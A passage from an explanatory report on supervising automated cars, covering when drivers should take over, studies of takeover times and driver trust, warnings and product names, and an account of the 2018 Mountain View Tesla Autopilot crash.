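| Late takeover by a distracted driver | 1 | 10% | 4.6 | 37 |
| Stop in a quiet side street | 2 | All | 2 | 2 |
| Stop on a hard shoulder | 10 | All | 10 | 10 |
| Stop in a live motorway lane | 100 | All | 100 | 100 |

When the chance of a dangerous error is 2 percent, an attentive driver should take over wherever the car is. If the driver is distracted, the car should stop in a side street but continue on the motorway. At 20 percent, the car should pull onto the hard shoulder if there is one. If it can only stop in a live lane, an attentive driver should always take over. With a distracted driver, stopping there becomes the best option only when the chance of a dangerous error exceeds 55 percent. These results assume that stopping removes the danger completely, but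 it doesn't always, and a stop can itself injure people.

A driver can also take over first and then stop somewhere safer. This is usually sensible after a mechanical fault, because a problem such as a damaged brake remains when a human is driving. After a software error, a takeover alone may be enough.

Aircraft designers have applied similar reasoning to warnings. Inagaki describes airliners that delay the fire bell if an engine catches fire late in the take-off run. The bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches, for example, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it passes the speed at which the crew must decide whether to continue. A crew that tried to stop after passing that speed could run off the runway, so a loud alarm might prompt the more dangerous response.

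### Updating the estimate after an error

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It shows how much a single unexplained braking, as in the motorway example, should change the driver's estimate of the probability that a sensor is failing.

Suppose that one car in 1,000 has a failing sensor, that a healthy car brakes for no reason in one minute out of 1,000, and that a car with a failing sensor does so in one minute out of five. Of a million cars, 1,000 would have a failing sensor, and 200 of those would brake for no reason in a given minute. So would 999 of the 999,000 healthy cars. Of the 1,199 cars that braked, 200, or about 17 percent, would therefore have a failing sensor.

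The event raises the chance of needless braking in the next minute from about 0.12 percent to about 3.4 percent, because there is now a 17 percent chance that the car belongs to the group that brakes needlessly one minute in five. If every repeat were dangerous, an attentive driver with a threshold of 0.5 percent should take over. If only one repeat in ten were dangerous, the chance of a dangerous repeat would be 0.34 percent, and the driver could let the car continue.

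A second needless braking in the following minute would change that decision. The chance of a failing sensor would rise to about 98 percent, and the chance of a third braking to about 20 percent. Even if only one in ten such brakings were dangerous, the risk would be about 2 percent, four times the threshold. If ten quiet minutes followed the first braking instead, the chance of a repeat would fall back to about 0.5 percent, assuming the car was still driving in similar conditions. If low sun caused the braking, ten minutes of driving in the other direction would show little about whether it would happen again.

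The absence of a warning is also evidence. If the car reports 90 percent of failing sensors, the lack of a warning after the first braking reduces the chance of a repeat from 3.4 percent to about 0.5 percent. If it reports only 10 percent, the chance remains above 3 percent. The ResQu model includes this kind of update and calculates a separate decision threshold for each output of the automation. It assumes that the person knows how sensitive the automation is and how readily it raises an alarm, but few drivers know this.

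### How drivers weighed gains and losses

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether drivers choose the option with the highest expected value when an automated car makes a suggestion. To measure how much people valued each outcome, they first used an online questionnaire in which 315 people in China rated 12 combinations of a system's suggestion and a driver's decision. The scale ran from −10 to +10, and its ends stood for extremes such as causing a death or saving a life. The combinations covered three tasks: avoiding a collision at a junction, overtaking a slow vehicle and choosing a route. Participants had to assume that the system was always right.

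The average ratings for the collision task were:

| Driver's decision | System suggests avoiding | System suggests not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Do not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Because the system was always right in the questionnaire, its suggestion shows whether the threat was real. Participants therefore rated failing to avoid a real threat 9.53 points lower than avoiding it, and avoiding a threat that did not exist 2.52 points lower than not intervening. By the driver's rule above, these ratings imply a threshold of about 21 percent. This is far higher than 0.5 percent because participants rated the missed intervention as less than four times as bad as the needless one. A scale from −10 to +10 leaves little room to express that a death is thousands of times worse than a short delay.

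The overtaking ratings are odder, because participants gave a slightly positive value (0.55) to overtaking against the system's advice, even though the questionnaire had told them that it could cause an accident. They gave −2.74 to staying behind when the system suggested overtaking. They may have been thinking more about lost time than about the risk.

The researchers then weighted these ratings by the system's accuracy. For each decision, they multiplied its rating if the suggestion was right by the accuracy, multiplied its rating if the suggestion was wrong by one minus the accuracy, and added the two results. The total for a participant's actual choices is the *actual achieved gain*, and the highest total available is the *optimal perceived gain*. The difference between them shows how far the participant fell short of the best choices, according to the questionnaire ratings.

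In the second study, 54 people each made 36 decisions in a driving simulator on a desktop monitor. Before each trial, a voice announced that the system was 60, 90 or 99 percent accurate. The car drove itself for 15 to 60 seconds, described the task and made a suggestion. The picture then froze until the participant pressed a key. Participants did not see the results of their choices.

With no time limit, participants' gain averaged 15.4 percent below the optimum. They followed more suggestions as the announced accuracy rose, though the share they followed stayed below that accuracy. They followed the fewest in the collision task, but the difference between tasks was not statistically significant. Some described calculating a strategy. Others may have relied more on the system when its accuracy was higher, which would also have brought them close to the optimum.

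The third study again had 54 participants who each completed 36 trials, but the time limit was 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds. The announced accuracy was always 90 percent.

| Time allowed | Shortfall from the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 48.8% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38.4% |
| 2.5 seconds | 24.4% |
| No limit (second study, all accuracy levels) | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that choices approach the optimum when drivers have more than about 3.5 seconds. That figure is the average time participants took in the second study. It was not tested as a time limit, and the longest limit in the third study was 2.5 seconds. The results show that choices improved with more time, but not that they improved sharply at 3.5 seconds.

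Under time pressure, participants turned to simple strategies. One explained, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." According to the paper's summary, participants shifted to avoiding collisions whatever the system suggested, but the detailed results are more mixed. With less time, they followed the system more often in the collision task and chose the cautious option more often in the other two tasks. Following the system is not the same as avoiding a collision, because the system can suggest not avoiding.

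The researchers call this caution irrational, but whether it is depends on how much worse a collision is than a needless swerve. If a 90 percent accurate system suggests not avoiding, their method puts the chance of a collision at 10 percent. That is below the 21 percent threshold for avoiding that the ratings imply, so the participant should follow the suggestion. But a driver who considers a collision 200 times worse than a needless swerve has a threshold of 0.5 percent and should avoid. By that driver's values, always avoiding is the best strategy, and it takes almost no time to apply.

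The method also treats accuracy as the chance that a given suggestion is right, which holds only if threats and false threats are about equally common. In traffic, real threats are rarer. If one junction in 100 had a real threat, and the system was right 90 percent of the time with or without one, a suggestion not to avoid would be wrong about once in 900 times. The driver could then follow it even with a threshold of 0.5 percent. A suggestion to avoid would be right about 8 percent of the time, but the driver should still obey it because 8 percent is above the threshold.

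### Alarms for decisions that drivers tend to get wrong

In a fourth study, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve hurried decisions with an alarm. Eight people (average age 23.6) completed 12 trials in each of three conditions. In the first condition, three beeps sounded before every suggestion. In the second, they sounded only where earlier participants had tended to choose badly, which was in overtaking and route choices with 0.5 or 1.5 seconds to decide. The third had no alarm.

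Participants achieved 79.0 percent of the optimum with the selective alarm, 40.5 percent with the constant alarm and 29.0 percent with none. The selective alarm raised the share of correct decisions by 38.4 percent compared with no alarm, but by only 4.3 percent compared with the constant alarm. Some participants said that continual beeping made them indifferent to it, which fits the "cry wolf" effect.

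Four other people then tried alarms that combined sound with a pop-up display. They achieved 79.4 percent of the optimum when the display appeared only in urgent cases, 49.3 percent with the display alone and 35.0 percent with no alert. They achieved 70.1 percent with a constant alert, though the paper describes that alert as sound and display in one place and as sound only in another.

Groups of eight and four participants are too small to show how well such alarms work. Without an alarm, the group of eight also did much worse than the 54 participants in the timed study, even though both groups had the same three time limits. Some of that difference may come from the accuracy levels, which varied in the alarm study, and some may be chance.

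### How long a takeover takes

Participants in the simulator decided with a keystroke, but a driver on the road also has to look up, understand the scene, and move their hands and feet. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time started at the takeover request, or at the hazard if there was no request, and ended when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

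The typical takeover therefore begins in less than 3.5 seconds, even though that time includes physical movement. If the keystroke results apply to real cars, many drivers act before they have time to weigh the options. But the two figures are not strictly comparable. Participants in the untimed study had no reason to hurry, and the paper is inconsistent about whether timing began at the takeover request or at the end of the spoken suggestion.

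Drivers also respond faster in urgent situations, averaging 2.25 seconds compared with 3.95 seconds when there is little urgency. The quickest responses may therefore reflect pressure rather than good preparation.

In experiments that compared two conditions directly, drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Takeovers were 0.58 seconds faster with a request than without one, and 1.41 seconds faster when the request included sound than when it was purely visual, though few studies made that last comparison. Drivers were a full second faster on their second takeover than on their first, so experiments that average several takeovers may underestimate how long drivers need for a real one after months without any.

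These averages don't show how long the slowest drivers took. Martens and Zhang, who worked on the meta-analysis, caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers may have taken much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The meta-analysis also did not measure how well people drove after taking over, so a driver who grabbed the wheel after one second and swerved into the next lane would have a fast takeover time.

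Even without an emergency, drivers in a University of Southampton study needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take over, according to Popular Science's *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars*. The researchers advised designers to plan for that range instead of an average.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles to find out how much warning a Level 3 car should give. Experiments commonly allow seven seconds between the takeover request and when the system reaches its limit, but some researchers consider this too short for distracted drivers. The studies the review compares recommend 5 to 15 seconds. From most of those recommendations, Liang and colleagues calculated that drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over and had another 6 seconds to complete the manoeuvre.

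The review found that results improve as drivers get more time than they need to take over, but worsen if the warning comes far too early. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin, though researchers have not established how large that margin should be.

Most of these measurements come from simulators. In reports from four manufacturers covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of just 1.14 seconds. Those drivers may have been watching the road more closely than people in a simulator, or may have faced simpler situations. Zhang and colleagues, however, think drivers would make worse decisions in real danger than in their simulator study, because the danger would increase anxiety and mental load.

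### Costs and probabilities that drivers do not know

Participants in the decision study heard the system's accuracy before every trial. Drivers on a motorway have no such figure, and a single percentage would not be enough anyway, because it combines misses with false alarms. If two systems are both 99 percent accurate, one may make nearly all its errors by braking needlessly and the other by failing to brake, and a driver should respond to them differently.

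The values of the outcomes are just as uncertain, and much of the harm falls on people outside the car. The questionnaire measured how drivers valued the outcomes, but not how pedestrians or the driver behind a car stopped in its lane would value them. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A regulator could, for example, set a maximum rate of missed failures to protect people outside the car, even if drivers would accept a higher rate to save time.

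A developer with records from thousands of cars can estimate how often needless braking comes before a sensor fault, and can program a warning accordingly. A driver has only their own trips. After 100 trips without a dangerous error, the driver can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of one is below about 3 percent per trip. Showing that it is below 0.5 percent would take about 600 such trips, and a software update partway through could make the earlier ones irrelevant.

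## What drivers expect of the system: experiments on watching, trusting and failing to act

Drivers form expectations long before they have made the hundreds of trips needed for a reliable estimate. On a test track in Sweden, 30 minutes of smooth driving convinced some people that their car would deal with an object lying in its lane. They were looking at the road as the car approached the object but did not act in time.

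### Thirty faultless minutes, then an object in the lane

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. All were employees of Volvo Cars, where the researchers also worked, but none worked on developing driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and kept a constant distance behind another XC90, which a robot drove at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic. The drivers had to supervise the car and could override it at any time by steering or braking.

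After half an hour, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed videos of 76 of these drivers and found that the leading car swerved about three seconds, or 60 metres, before the object. About eight seconds earlier, the drivers had a brief view of the object as they came through a bend, before the leading car hid it again.

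In the first experiment, the test car braked for the dummy by itself. The 30 drivers had heard only that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole trip and that they should supervise it anyway. They received no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, one of them for almost 40. One driver was asleep when the dummy appeared. Only one driver started steering before the car braked.

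In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, so the driver had to avoid the object. The researchers also prepared these drivers better. Those in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility, and a message appeared on the instrument display if they looked away for too long. Those in the third had 30 minutes of training, usually between a day and two weeks before the drive. It covered the car's inability to detect objects on the road and included a scenario in which the driver has to brake or steer around an obstacle. Half of this group also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

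| Preparation | Reminders | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes on the road | Dummy car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Dummy car | 5 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object. With a sample of this size, the true rate for similar drivers could plausibly be from about 19 to 39 percent, and groups of 15 are too small to show which preparation worked best. Of the drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel, nine (30 percent) crashed, and seven of those nine had their hands on it 15 seconds before the collision.

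The reminders did change where people looked. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the object, drivers with reminders looked at the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. The experiments could not measure how many crashes the reminders prevented, because no group drove without them in a car that failed to brake.

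### Why looking was not enough

Most drivers who crashed explained that they had trusted the car. One had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers who crashed in the second and third experiments rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues report that only drivers with high trust crashed, and that 95 percent of those who crashed had expected the car to act.

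A driver with that expectation can follow the rule for intervening correctly and still crash. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that the car will brake sees only a 0.1 percent chance that it won't, which is below the earlier threshold of 0.5 percent, so they have no reason to act. Their mistake is in estimating how likely the car is to brake, and looking harder at the bag does not correct it.

Drivers who wait to see what the car does use up the time they need to act. In the first experiment, the car began braking two seconds before it would have hit the dummy. A driver in the later experiments who waited for braking at that point had less than two seconds left, and drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to begin taking over. Those already watching the road may be quicker, but they still have little time to spare.

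The half-hour of faultless driving was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Some drivers said they trusted the car because it had kept its lane and its distance so well. It had shown that it could follow a moving vehicle but had not yet met a stationary object. Even seeing a car stop can mislead a driver. The BBC's *Are drivers misled by semi-automated cars?* describes a demonstration by Thatcham Research with a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On the first run, the Tesla followed another car and stopped when that car reached standing traffic. On the second, the car in front changed lanes at the last moment and the Tesla hit a stationary dummy. A driver who had seen only the first run would probably have expected the Tesla to stop again.

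Attention still mattered. In the third experiment, 38 percent of the drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the whole half-hour in which 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road. High trust may have caused drivers both to look away and to fail to act. The clearest evidence of mistaken expectations comes from the second experiment, in which all five drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road for the entire last five seconds.

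Victor and colleagues interpret this using a theory that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, including Victor, applied to driving in *Great expectations* (2017). In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what will happen next, and people act to reduce the difference between prediction and experience. When the car drives smoothly, nothing contradicts the prediction that it will cope, so nothing prompts the driver to step in. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is untested. Alternatively, some drivers may have looked straight at the object without noticing it. Four of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had not seen the bag before the leading car moved aside, although their eyes had been on the road when it was first visible.

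Another weakness of the trust ratings is that drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just hit a bag without braking may cite trust because it is the easiest explanation. The setting probably encouraged inaction too. Two members of the research team sat in the car, one as a backup driver, and some participants remarked that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. The 28 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in traffic, but the experiment does show that watching the road does not guarantee a response, even from people who have recently learned that they must act.

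Some evidence suggests that this kind of trust also develops outside the test track. In *Do you trust me?*, participants first spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, while an experimenter steered from the back seat. When the car later swerved to avoid a suddenly revealed hazard, most did not intervene, which was reasonable because the car was already avoiding the hazard. The researchers inferred trust from the lack of intervention and did not measure it separately.

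### Drivers who knew that errors were coming

A simulator study at Delft University of Technology largely prepared participants for the automation to fail. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets and had them overtake slower traffic on a winding rural road. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider, and would hit the rider unless the participant corrected its path. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the system was still in development, might "falsely detect objects" and could cause a collision, and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

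Each participant drove one manual trial and eight automated ones, all lasting less than two minutes. The car kept to 50 km/h, and participants controlled only the steering. In half of the automated trials they used *haptic shared control*, in which the driver and the automation turn the wheel together and the driver can feel which way the automation is pulling. In the other half they used *traded control*, in which only one of them steers at a time. The driver took full control by turning the wheel with more than a small force, and the automation gradually resumed steering after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

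With shared control, participants reacted to the error about 1.3 standard deviations sooner, kept a larger margin before a possible collision, and used less peak force. They also took over more often, but the researchers had to count takeovers differently in the two modes. With shared control, each new instance of opposing forces on the wheel counted as a takeover. The definition of reaction time also differed slightly, so part of the measured advantage may come from these differences in definition.

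George and colleagues also asked participants how much in control they felt. The researchers expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but participants gave higher ratings in trials where they reacted later. The researchers suggest that late reactions need larger corrections, which may feel more like being in charge. The data supported only one of the 15 links they predicted between ratings and behaviour: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them.

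Participants felt highly responsible for the driving in both modes. The researchers infer that telling people they were responsible was enough for them to accept it, even where the system's limits may have made that responsibility hard to fulfil. A warning that makes drivers feel responsible may therefore not prepare them to intervene. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) separates readiness into four parts: eyes on the road, a grasp of the situation, the intention to step in, and the ability to steer or brake as needed. These develop at different rates, so a driver who glances up and replies "I'm ready" may have only the first.

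The participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. George and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as preliminary evidence for their way of measuring control, not as general findings about people and automation. They also note that neither steering mode was state of the art. The study provides little evidence about rare errors, because participants encountered an error every couple of minutes and had good reason to expect more.

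Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, also studied steering errors that came without a warning. How quickly drivers responded and how they corrected the steering depended on the severity of the failure and on how mentally busy they were. The model the researchers built from these results predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. This suggests that drivers can respond too late even when they are supposed to be watching for errors.

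### What an introduction changes

Thirty minutes of training left more than a quarter of drivers unprepared. Two other experiments suggest that information given beforehand does affect drivers, though the effect depends on what they then experience.

*The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) reports an experiment in which 51 people read one of three descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a set speed and slows down for the vehicle ahead. One group read a correct description, another read one that left out the system's problems, and a third read about problems that would never occur. All then drove a 56-kilometre motorway route in a simulator three times over six weeks.

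Trust and acceptance rose steadily in the group with the correct description. They also rose, from a lower starting point, in the group that had read about imaginary problems. Both fell and did not recover in the group that had not been warned about the real problems. Drivers seem to forgive an error more easily when they know about it in advance.

All three groups came to understand the system more accurately with use, but drivers tended to forget limits that they had read about and never encountered. This may have happened on the Swedish track, where drivers had learned that the car would not detect objects in the road and then spent half an hour without needing that knowledge. Drivers are particularly likely to forget a limit that matters only once in several years of driving.

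In *Introduction matters*, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave 40 people information that either promoted or lowered trust before a 17-minute simulated motorway drive at Level 3. Those given the trust-promoting information looked at the road less and spent more time on a separate task. In a critical situation, they took over more than a second later on average than the other group. Six of them hit an obstacle, while nobody in the other group did.

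These collisions occurred in a short drive soon after the introduction, so drivers had little time to forget what they had been told. The result means that an enthusiastic introduction can do harm even when the car is unchanged. It does not show that less trust is always better, since drivers who distrust a system that works will take over needlessly.

### How errors change trust

A single error does not reliably correct an overconfident driver. Halfway through the drive in Victor and colleagues' second experiment, the car slowly drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers let it drift until it returned by itself, which took between 8 and 18 seconds. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Drivers may have regained their trust in the meantime or seen no connection between drifting and failing to detect an object. Those who did nothing also saw the car correct itself, which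 could have reassured them.

In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025), an automated vehicle's performance significantly predicted how much people trusted it, but the information they had received beforehand did not. Seventy people watched recordings of automated vehicles, some driving without fault and some making errors such as failing to get through a construction zone. Before watching, one group received information about the vehicles' risks, including accident rates, another about their safety benefits, and a third received no such information.

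Emotions accounted for part of this effect. Seeing errors changed how confident, anxious or hostile viewers felt, and those feelings were associated with higher or lower trust. But the participants watched videos at a desk, so the study could not show whether they would have braked. Risk information had no significant effect, though it may still have one that the study did not detect.

Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, studied errors in what the vehicle tells its riders, such as a wrong explanation of what it is doing. The effect of these errors on trust depended on the driving situation. Riders should separate their trust in the car's explanations from their trust in its driving, because a car can explain a safe manoeuvre badly or fluently explain one it is about to get wrong. Feng warns that a good conversation after a driving error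 could restore people's acceptance before the driving has improved.

### Product names and marketing

Most drivers hear a system's name before they read its manual, if they read it at all. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, asked about 2,000 American drivers what they thought was safe while using each of five Level 2 systems, giving them the systems' names but not the makers'. For "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than about a third for any of the other four names. Many respondents may already have known Autopilot from news reports or Tesla's advertising, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the name itself. The survey also didn't measure how people drive when using these systems.

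In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because drivers had to supervise both systems. Tesla warned drivers to stay attentive, but the DMV argued that these warnings contradicted the impression the advertising gave. An administrative law judge found against Tesla, and in December 2025 the DMV adopted a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars but delayed it to give Tesla time to comply. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and that the suspension would not go ahead.

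The case established that a name can mislead buyers under California law, but it did not establish how many crashes the name caused or how many its removal will prevent. People who already own the cars have expectations from years of using them. The United Kingdom has chosen to restrict such terms by law in advance.

Other companies have changed their wording too. After What Car? published tests of driver-assistance systems, Volvo confirmed that it would remove "semi-autonomous" from its marketing material. The tests also show that a more modest name would still leave much unexplained. The adaptive cruise control in Volvo's Pilot Assist did not respond to a stationary vehicle, but the car's separate emergency braking helped. A driver who sees the car slow down for a stopped vehicle cannot easily tell which system was responsible, or whether the car would also slow down at a higher speed.

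### Announcing error rates or naming situations

Telling drivers how often the system errs could correct their expectations. A published error rate could help a buyer compare two cars, or help a regulator notice that an update has made a car worse, but it is much less useful to a driver in the seconds before a crash.

Avetisyan and colleagues gave participants risk information that included a rate of 9.1 accidents per million miles for self-driving vehicles, against 4.1 for human drivers. The researchers used these figures to influence how risky the vehicles seemed, and they are not a current estimate. Even the higher rate is only about one accident per 110,000 miles. At 60 mph, or a mile a minute, the chance of an accident in any given minute would be about 1 in 110,000, far below a threshold of 0.5 percent, so a driver who relied on the average would never intervene.

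Naming a situation in which the car often fails changes the calculation. Suppose a driver knows that the car fails to brake half the time (an invented figure) when the vehicle ahead swerves and reveals something stationary. When that happens, the chance of a dangerous error rises to 100 times the threshold. The driver doesn't need to know the exact figure, only what to watch for and how to respond, for example: "If the car in front swerves, be ready to brake, because this car may not see a stationary object ahead."

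The strongest evidence against relying on warnings to drivers is Victor and colleagues' third experiment, in which 16 of 60 drivers crashed even though they had been told what kind of object in the road the car could miss. But the training covered many other limits too, including potholes, high kerbs, faint lane markings, roadworks, pedestrians and animals, and the drivers then had to recognise the situation on the track by themselves. A shorter warning tied to the swerve might have worked better, though nobody tested one.

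Even a driver who knows where a system makes errors may keep using it there, as a Tesla driver did before his fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018. No list of situations can be complete, and the same system may detect one stopped car and miss the next. Manufacturers should therefore name the known situations and add that others exist, though this will make the warning less memorable as well as more accurate.

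Practice might help drivers remember a warning for longer. A new driver could approach a soft dummy on a closed course and find out that the car does not brake. Beggiato and Krems's results suggest that drivers would remember this limit better after experiencing it, although encountering the drift on the Swedish track did not protect everyone from the next error.

Victor and colleagues conclude that the car should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and the system only assists. Shared steering, as tested in Delft, is one way to try to make that role clear, because the driver never stops steering. Shared steering would not have helped with braking, which the Delft participants could not control.

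### Whether warnings would put people off a useful system

Warnings may discourage people from using systems that would make them safer. Avetisyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which information about risks, especially descriptions of possible failures, lowered trust and made people more reluctant to use automated vehicles, even when they also saw data on the overall safety benefits.

This is a good reason to withhold a warning only if the warning does too little to improve the driving of those who still use the system. Suppose that manual drivers have 10 crashes over some distance, and that drivers who use the system without a warning have 9. If 80 percent of drivers use it, the average is 9.2. Suppose also that a warning reduces use to 50 percent, but the remaining users intervene in time more often and have only 7 crashes. The average then falls to 8.5. If the warning reduces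 their crashes only to 8.8, the average rises to 9.4. With these invented numbers, the warning reduces crashes overall only if users' crashes fall below 8.4.

The Swedish results suggest that a warning alone does not always achieve that much. Omitting the warning is also risky for the manufacturer, because in Beggiato and Krems's experiment the drivers who had not been told about the problems were the ones who lost trust and did not regain it. Those who had expected more problems than they encountered became more willing to use the system over the six weeks. The experiment took place in a simulator and had every participant drive with the system, so it cannot show how many people would have refused to try it after reading the warning.

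## A driver who kept using Autopilot after it erred: Mountain View, 2018

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer, drove a Tesla to work. On some mornings, Autopilot steered the car out of its lane at a junction on the way, and he steered it back. On 23 March 2018, it left the lane there again, on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. Huang did not respond, and the car hit the end of a concrete barrier at 114 km/h (71 mph). He died in hospital that afternoon.

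Each time the car steered wrongly, Huang had to decide whether to correct it and, afterwards, whether to use Autopilot at that junction again. Even a driver who has successfully corrected the car many times can be wrong to keep using Autopilot there.

### The earlier trips

At the junction, the far-left lane exits to State Route 85, and the lane beside it, which Huang used, continues straight. A *gore*, a paved triangle that vehicles must not enter, separates the two lanes. It widens over 192 metres until it reaches the barrier.

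The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), its final report on the crash, describes two earlier incidents in the car's data, on 27 February and 19 March 2018. In both, Autopilot steered left and Huang steered back right within two seconds. The car detected his hands on the wheel both times. The data contained no GPS positions, so the investigators used his daily routine to infer that both incidents probably happened near the gore. On 19 March he texted a friend, in Mandarin, that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

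Huang's family described a more frequent problem. Claims Journal (2020), quoting the NTSB's case documents, reports that the car had steered towards the spot "many times" and that Huang had told his brother and his wife about it. He also tried to show his family the problem, according to the Antigua Observer. The family gave these accounts after his death, but the text message and the car's data support them. The investigators examined data only from between 9 and 10 a.m. on 15 days, although Huang had owned the car since November. They acknowledged that there could have been other incidents.

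It is less clear whether Huang told Tesla about the gore. The car was at a Tesla service centre from 6 to 12 March, partly because of a navigation fault that had disabled the cruise control. Palo Alto Online (2020) reports that the service adviser could not reproduce that fault and did not remember whether Huang had mentioned the gore.

Tesla installed new software during the visit, between the two recorded incidents. The second incident happened within a week of the update, which would have shown a driver that the new software had not fixed the steering. Tesla then tried 13 times to send the car another update, but each attempt failed because of a poor connection. That update would have changed how the car processed camera images, but nobody has established whether it would have prevented the crash.

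### The last ten seconds

Huang left his son's preschool at 8:59 a.m. and crashed 28 minutes later. Autopilot had been on for the last 19 minutes, with the cruise control set to 121 km/h (75 mph) in a 105 km/h (65 mph) zone. A slower car ahead kept him below the set speed.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Distance to barrier | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 106 km/h | 286 m | The car follows another vehicle, about 25 m behind it |
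| 5.9 | 103 km/h | 171 m | Autopilot steers left towards the gore; the car detects no hands on the wheel |
| 3.9 | 100 km/h | 114 m | The car is fully inside the gore, no longer detects a vehicle ahead and begins to accelerate |
| 1.9 | 105 km/h | 58 m | The car continues to accelerate |
| 0 | 114 km/h | 0 m | The car hits the barrier, with no braking or steering by Huang |

If Huang had corrected the steering within two seconds, as he did on the earlier trips, he would have had almost four seconds to spare. Nothing blocked his view of the barrier by then.

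A strategy game was the frontmost app on the driver's work phone when he crashed, and the phone's data use over the previous 11.5 minutes matched online play. The phone's logs could not show whether he was holding it, but the NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him. The logs also showed the same game running during his commute on each of the four previous mornings, including 19 March, when he corrected the car, though he may have put the phone down before the junction that day.

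Autopilot gave no warning when it left the lane, which makes this a silent error. The NTSB could not establish exactly why it steered left. Tesla's engineers thought it had probably lost track of the lane lines briefly or picked up a stronger line on the left. The line on the right of the gore was faded, and the low sun was almost straight ahead. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, Autopilot found a "high-confidence" lane line again about 3.5 seconds before impact, when the car was already in the middle of the gore. Autopilot was apparently following the gore's two edges as if they marked a lane.

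The other systems did what Tesla had designed them to do. With no vehicle ahead, the cruise control returned to its set speed. The collision warning and emergency braking were built to detect vehicles, not barriers. The hands-on-wheel monitor allowed up to three minutes of hands-off driving in those conditions, and it had issued no alert in the last 15 minutes. The car may not have had a failure at all under SAE's narrow definition.

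The barrier became more dangerous to hit between the first recorded incident, in February, and the second, but Huang could not have known this from Autopilot's error. The barrier's end had a *crash attenuator*, a metal cushion that collapses to slow a vehicle. On 12 March a Toyota Prius hit the attenuator at more than 120 km/h and crushed it, and the Prius driver survived. The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage, and the state's road agency replaced the attenuator only on 26 March. According to the NTSB, Huang would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

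### Correcting an error and continuing to use the system

Taking over was plainly right when the car steered towards the gore. Whether to use Autopilot again the next morning depends on how likely the car is to repeat the error and how likely the driver is to fail to correct it. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the chance of a crash on each trip.

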